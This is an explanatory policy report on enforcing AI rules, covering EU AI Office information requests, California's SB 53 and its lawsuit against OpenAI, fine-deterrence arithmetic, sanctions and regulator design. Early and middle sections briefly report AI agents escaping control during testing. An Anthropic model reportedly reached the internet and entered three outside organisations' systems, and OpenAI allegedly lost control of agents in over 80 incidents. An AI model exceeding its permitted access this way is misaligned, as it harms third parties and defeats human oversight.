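The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, and that the Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. The Commission did not name the companies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement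 Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission left out some developers because it had recently been in close dialogue with them.

In October the AI Office turned to two incidents from the summer, the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face and a test in which an Anthropic model reached the internet and got into the systems of three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. By late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

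Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the Act covers what happens inside a laboratory, which a case would test. Lawyers told reporters that the research exemption covers testing, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The Commission's argument looks stronger for a model that is already on sale, because the duty to assess its risks continues after release. If the Commission lost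 a case over unreleased models, it would struggle to enforce almost any rule about training before the developer put the model on sale.

### Thirty-six evaluators

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier in the year, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that 40 people worked on AI safety across the whole AI Office.

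Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that about 65 models will be above 10^25 FLOP in December 2026, which would be nearly two for each evaluator. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models, which would be between four and five for each. One thorough investigation can occupy a team for months, as METR's work at Anthropic did, so the AI Office will have to leave most models uninvestigated.

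The think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost $32 million a year, less than a quarter of the cost of chip time for one illustrative run. Uuk reports that Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders in November to build the capacity to check what developers declare, including their compute.

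### California's penalties and its lawsuit

Under SB 53, the attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

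California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.7% of the illustrative run's $139 million bill for chip time. The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. If the developer had promised to test at every doubling of compute and skipped all five tests in the earlier schedule, a court might count five violations. The penalty would then be at most $5 million, or 3.6% of the bill.

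When California went to court over the Hugging Face break-in, it relied on older and broader laws. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds:

- **Unfair competition.** California bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices.
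- **Public nuisance.** This law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards.

The California Office of the Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company did this knowingly. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the safeguards and detailed reports that followed the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

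The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, and had disclosed only 27. If a court treated 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation each by each defendant, the penalty would be $265,000. If it counted a million misled customers instead, the penalty would be $5 billion. A California appeals court accepted a large count in 2022, when it upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

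The case is at an early stage. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a lawsuit to respond, so a ruling on the main claims is unlikely before 2027 and could take far longer. Santa Clara County began a public nuisance case over lead paint in 2000, and the manufacturers settled it for $305 million in 2019. But the order Bonta wants could make a company change how it trains and tests its models, which SB 53 does not do.

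### How large does a fine have to be?

A company that only weighs costs against benefits will obey a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of having to pay, F is the fine and G is the gain from breaking the rule. At a 20% chance, the fine must be more than five times the gain.

Suppose a rule requires a two-week pause in the illustrative run. Ignoring it would save about $34 million in idle chip time.

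| Chance of paying | Fine needed, as a multiple of the gain | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | $680 million |
| 20% | 5 | $170 million |
| 50% | 2 | $68 million |
| 90% | 1.1 | $38 million |

The chance that a company pays a fine depends on proof and appeals as well as detection. If a regulator notices half of all breaches, proves half of those and wins 80% of the appeals, companies pay for 20% of breaches. More evaluators and better records would raise the first two figures. Raising the overall chance from 20% to 50% would increase the expected penalty as much as multiplying the fine by two and a half.

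If a breach has a 20% chance of being fined, California's $1 million penalty deters only breaches worth less than $200,000, the cost of two hours of chip time in the illustrative run. The European maximum is much larger. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined $600 million, enough at the same 20% chance to deter breaches worth up to $120 million. But the Commission has to keep fines proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce them. A fine at a tenth of the maximum would deter only breaches worth up to $12 million, so skipping the pause would still be profitable.

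Chip time may be the smaller part of what a developer gains by ignoring the pause. The same developer earns about $770 million every two weeks. If releasing its model two weeks earlier raised that amount by a tenth, ignoring the pause would be worth $111 million in all, and the fine would have to exceed $555 million. A fine also deters less if it is paid years later. To a company that discounts future costs by 10% a year, $600 million payable in five years is equivalent to about $370 million today.

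A young company with billions from investors but little revenue could gain far more from a breach than it would pay in fines. Its maximum fine would be €15 million, a little over a tenth of the cost of the training run.

The formula leaves out reputation, staff morale and the chance of losing customers, so it probably overstates how readily companies break rules. It also treats each company separately, although a fine on one can deter others. Shimshack and Ward found in 2005 that one additional fine on an American pulp and paper mill cut violations across its state by about two-thirds the following year, mostly because other mills took the regulator more seriously. This suggests that the AI Office's first case will matter well beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. If it ends without consequences, other developers will conclude that they need not take the office seriously.

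Heavy fines can also discourage companies from admitting what went wrong. If a company has a 20% chance of getting caught, reporting a breach lowers its expected fine only if doing so reduces the fine by more than 80%. The EU must take a developer's commitments into account when it sets a fine, but the Act sets no fixed discount for confessing.

### Stop orders, market bans and liability

Fines are only one way to make a breach costly. The table is based on the developer above, assuming that a fifth of its revenue comes from the EU.

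| Sanction | Approximate cost | Can anyone impose it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum SB 53 penalty for one violation | $1 million | Yes, a Californian court |
| Two-week halt to the illustrative run | $34 million | A Californian court might; the Commission's power is uncertain |
| Deleting the finished model | $139 million in chip time | American regulators have obtained this in settlements |
| Maximum EU fine | $600 million | Yes, the Commission |
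| Three-month EU market ban | $1 billion in revenue | Yes, the Commission |

Unlike a fine, which comes after the harm, a stop order can prevent it. A stop order also costs the developer about $100,000 an hour, so ten hours would cost about as much as California's maximum penalty. But a mistaken order costs an innocent company just as much, so stop orders suit breaches that an inspector can confirm quickly, such as an open internet connection.

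Ordering a company to delete a model takes away what it gained by breaking the rules. Under a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, the photo app Everalbum had to delete facial recognition models it had developed from customers' pictures without properly telling them. Deletion would be a severe penalty for a frontier developer, and would also hurt customers who had built products on the model. A deletion order also would not remove copies that thieves had taken or the developer had published.

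Market bans have worked quickly at least once. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. But that order affected one service in one country. An EU-wide ban on a model that hospitals and banks use every day would do so much damage that the Commission might hesitate to impose it, and developers know that. A market ban also doesn't affect a model that the company uses only internally.

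Liability lets victims sue for their losses, so it doesn't depend on a regulator's budget. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was 1,500 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. But liability deters too little when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. A developer with $20 billion in assets, for example, could pay only a fifth of $100 billion in damage. Liability also doesn't penalize near misses, because nobody has a loss to sue for.

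The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes clear that software counts as a product. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. It also covers only products that have been put on the market, which excludes models still in training.

### One regulator or several?

Safety and energy rules both rely on chip logs and meter readings. A single regulator could collect these records once, and would notice if a developer reported low compute but high energy use. Developers would also have only one office to deal with.

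A single regulator could also spot conflicts between rules that an energy agency working alone might miss. Suppose one law capped the run's energy use at 117 GWh and another required safety tests that used 2% of its compute. The developer would have to cut training to free about 2.3 GWh for the tests, unless the cap exempted them.

Enforcing safety, ethical and environmental rules takes different skills. Someone who can judge whether a model helps to build a pathogen is unlikely to know how to inspect a cooling system or a subcontractor's payroll. Labour inspectors and data protection authorities already do part of the ethical work, and a new agency would have to duplicate their skills or take over their staff.

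Energy figures are most useful when the public can compare them, but details of a model's dangerous abilities and security need protection. If one agency held both, it would have to separate the staff who publish information from those who keep it secret, which would give up some of the benefit of having a single agency.

The rules also start to apply at different points, because compute thresholds concern a model and site rules concern a building. A 70-megawatt site that only runs chatbots comes under energy rules even though no training happens there. If the developer split the illustrative run across ten sites, the model's compute would stay the same, but each site would have only 7 megawatts of computing equipment, far below the 75 megawatts at which Texas' rule on grid emergencies generally applies.

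Another reason for separation is to prevent an agency that can halt a run on safety grounds from using that threat in an argument about the politics of the training data.

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a hybrid system in which the European Commission and EU member states share enforcement of the Act, while labour, copyright and environmental law have their own authorities. The weakness of such a system is that each body sees only its own records. Britain's nuclear regulators offer a way to avoid this problem. The Office for Nuclear Regulation handles safety and security, and the Environment Agency handles waste and discharges, but they assess new reactor designs together. A similar arrangement would probably be best for AI training, with regulators making separate decisions based on one shared set of chip and power records.

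Whoever enforces the rules should not also promote the industry. The US Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both regulated and promoted nuclear power. The AI Office has the same tension because it works on AI innovation as well as enforcement.

### Would training move abroad?

Developers could respond to strict rules by training in another country. How much they would gain depends on whether the rule applies to the model or to the site. Europe's model rules reach any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, explains. Suppose a developer moved a run from Germany to Texas:

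| European rule | If the developer sells the model in the EU | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Compute notification and risk management | Still apply | Generally do not apply |
| Copyright policy | Still applies, wherever the copying took place | Does not apply |
| Record of the run's energy use | Still applies | Does not apply |
| Data centre label and planned efficiency standards | Do not apply | Do not apply |
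| Carbon price on the site's electricity | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The Commission could therefore ask for the run's energy figure, but it couldn't make the Texas site use less electricity or send inspectors there without American consent. At most, it could make certain records a condition of selling the model. The EU's 2023 deforestation law is a precedent. It will require importers of goods such as coffee and beef to show that the goods did not come from recently cleared forest. Its start has been delayed several times, partly because such proof is hard to collect from distant suppliers.

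OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California but much of their computing elsewhere. California's SB 53 places its duties on the developer, so they still apply if the chips move to another state, while the state's environmental rules apply only within California.

No good study measures how far AI rules have moved training runs. The five largest sites on Epoch AI's list are all in the United States, but American companies led the field long before the AI Act applied, and access to capital, chips and power explains their choice of sites better. Evidence from other industries points both ways:

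- **Factories.** Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed the research on environmental rules in 2017 and found that their effects on where companies put plants were small compared with those of wages, transport and demand.
- **Bitcoin mining.** After China banned it in 2021, the American share of the world's mining power rose from about 17% in April to 35% in August, according to Cambridge University's estimates. Some miners stayed in China and hid, and by early 2022 the country had about a fifth of the total again.
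- **Data centres.** During Singapore's pause on new sites, builders turned to Johor, just across the border in Malaysia.

Bitcoin mining is the closest technological parallel, since it also needs little more than chips and power. But China banned mining outright, whereas most proposals for AI would allow training under certain conditions. Mining machines also work separately and can run almost anywhere, unlike the chips in a frontier training run.

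The cost of moving gives a rough idea of which rules would lead developers to move their runs abroad. If equivalent chips abroad cost $2.10 an hour instead of $2, moving the illustrative run would add about $7 million. A developer would be unlikely to move to avoid writing a risk plan, or to save the roughly €3 million that the run's emissions would cost under the EU's carbon price. A 30-day wait for approval could be reason enough, since idle chips could cost up to $72 million, but moving would avoid the wait only if the rule applied to runs inside the country rather than to every model sold there.

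The developer could instead stop selling in that market. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU a forthcoming model that handled images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. It would make no sense for a company that earns $4 billion a year in Europe to leave to avoid a compliance bill of tens of millions. A company that gives its models away, or has few European customers, would lose much less by leaving.
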